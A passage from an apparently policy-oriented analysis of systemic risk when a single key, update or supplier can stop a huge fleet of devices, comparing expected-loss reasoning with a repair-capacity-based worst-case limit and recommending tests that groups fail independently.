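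Repair is the easiest of these effects to calculate. The $100 billion estimate assumed a recovery time of ten days however many devices had stopped. Suppose instead that technicians can restore 10 million devices a day:

| Devices stopped | Time to restore all | Average wait | Loss at $10 per device per day |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 million | 1 day | Half a day | $50 million |
| 1 billion | 100 days | 50 days | $500 billion |

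With 100 times as many devices, the loss is 10,000 times as large, because each owner also waits 100 times as long. The loss could be even larger, because the technicians' own phones and vans may have stopped working.

### Expected loss or a limit on the worst case

By these figures, dividing the fleet into 100 groups with separate keys, as suggested earlier for shutdown commands, would reduce the expected loss. If every group has its own 1% yearly chance of failure, the expected loss is 100 × 0.01 × $50 million, or $50 million a year, compared with $5 billion for a single fleet with the same 1% chance. If recovery always took ten days, dividing the fleet would not change the expected loss.

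Suppose the division costs $1 billion a year. Judged by expected loss, it is worthwhile only if the yearly chance of failure is above about 0.2%. Thirty years without a failure cannot establish whether the chance is above or below that level, because even a system with a 5% yearly chance of failure would have about a one-in-five chance of going 30 years without one.

The authority can limit the worst case instead of relying on that number. It could require that no single key, update or supplier be able to stop more devices than technicians can restore in three days, which here means 30 million. This limit depends on repair capacity, which the authority can measure in a rehearsal, rather than on the unmeasurable chance of an event that has never happened. Lopez and Nkameni similarly base the penalty in their model on the capital an insurer is willing to commit.

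A fixed limit treats a 1-in-50 disaster and a 1-in-a-million disaster alike, so the authority may spend heavily to prevent something that would never have happened. More keys also make evasion easier, as described earlier. The authority should therefore apply the limit to anything that can stop devices, and use expected loss to decide how much to spend on smaller failures and on evasion.

The limit holds only if the groups fail separately. A flaw that stopped all 100 groups would still cause the full $500 billion loss. If such a flaw had a 0.1% chance of occurring each year, its expected cost would be $500 million a year, ten times that of all the separate failures combined. Before relying on the limit, the authority should take everything that serves one group out of service, including its servers, keys and staff, and check that the other 99 keep working.
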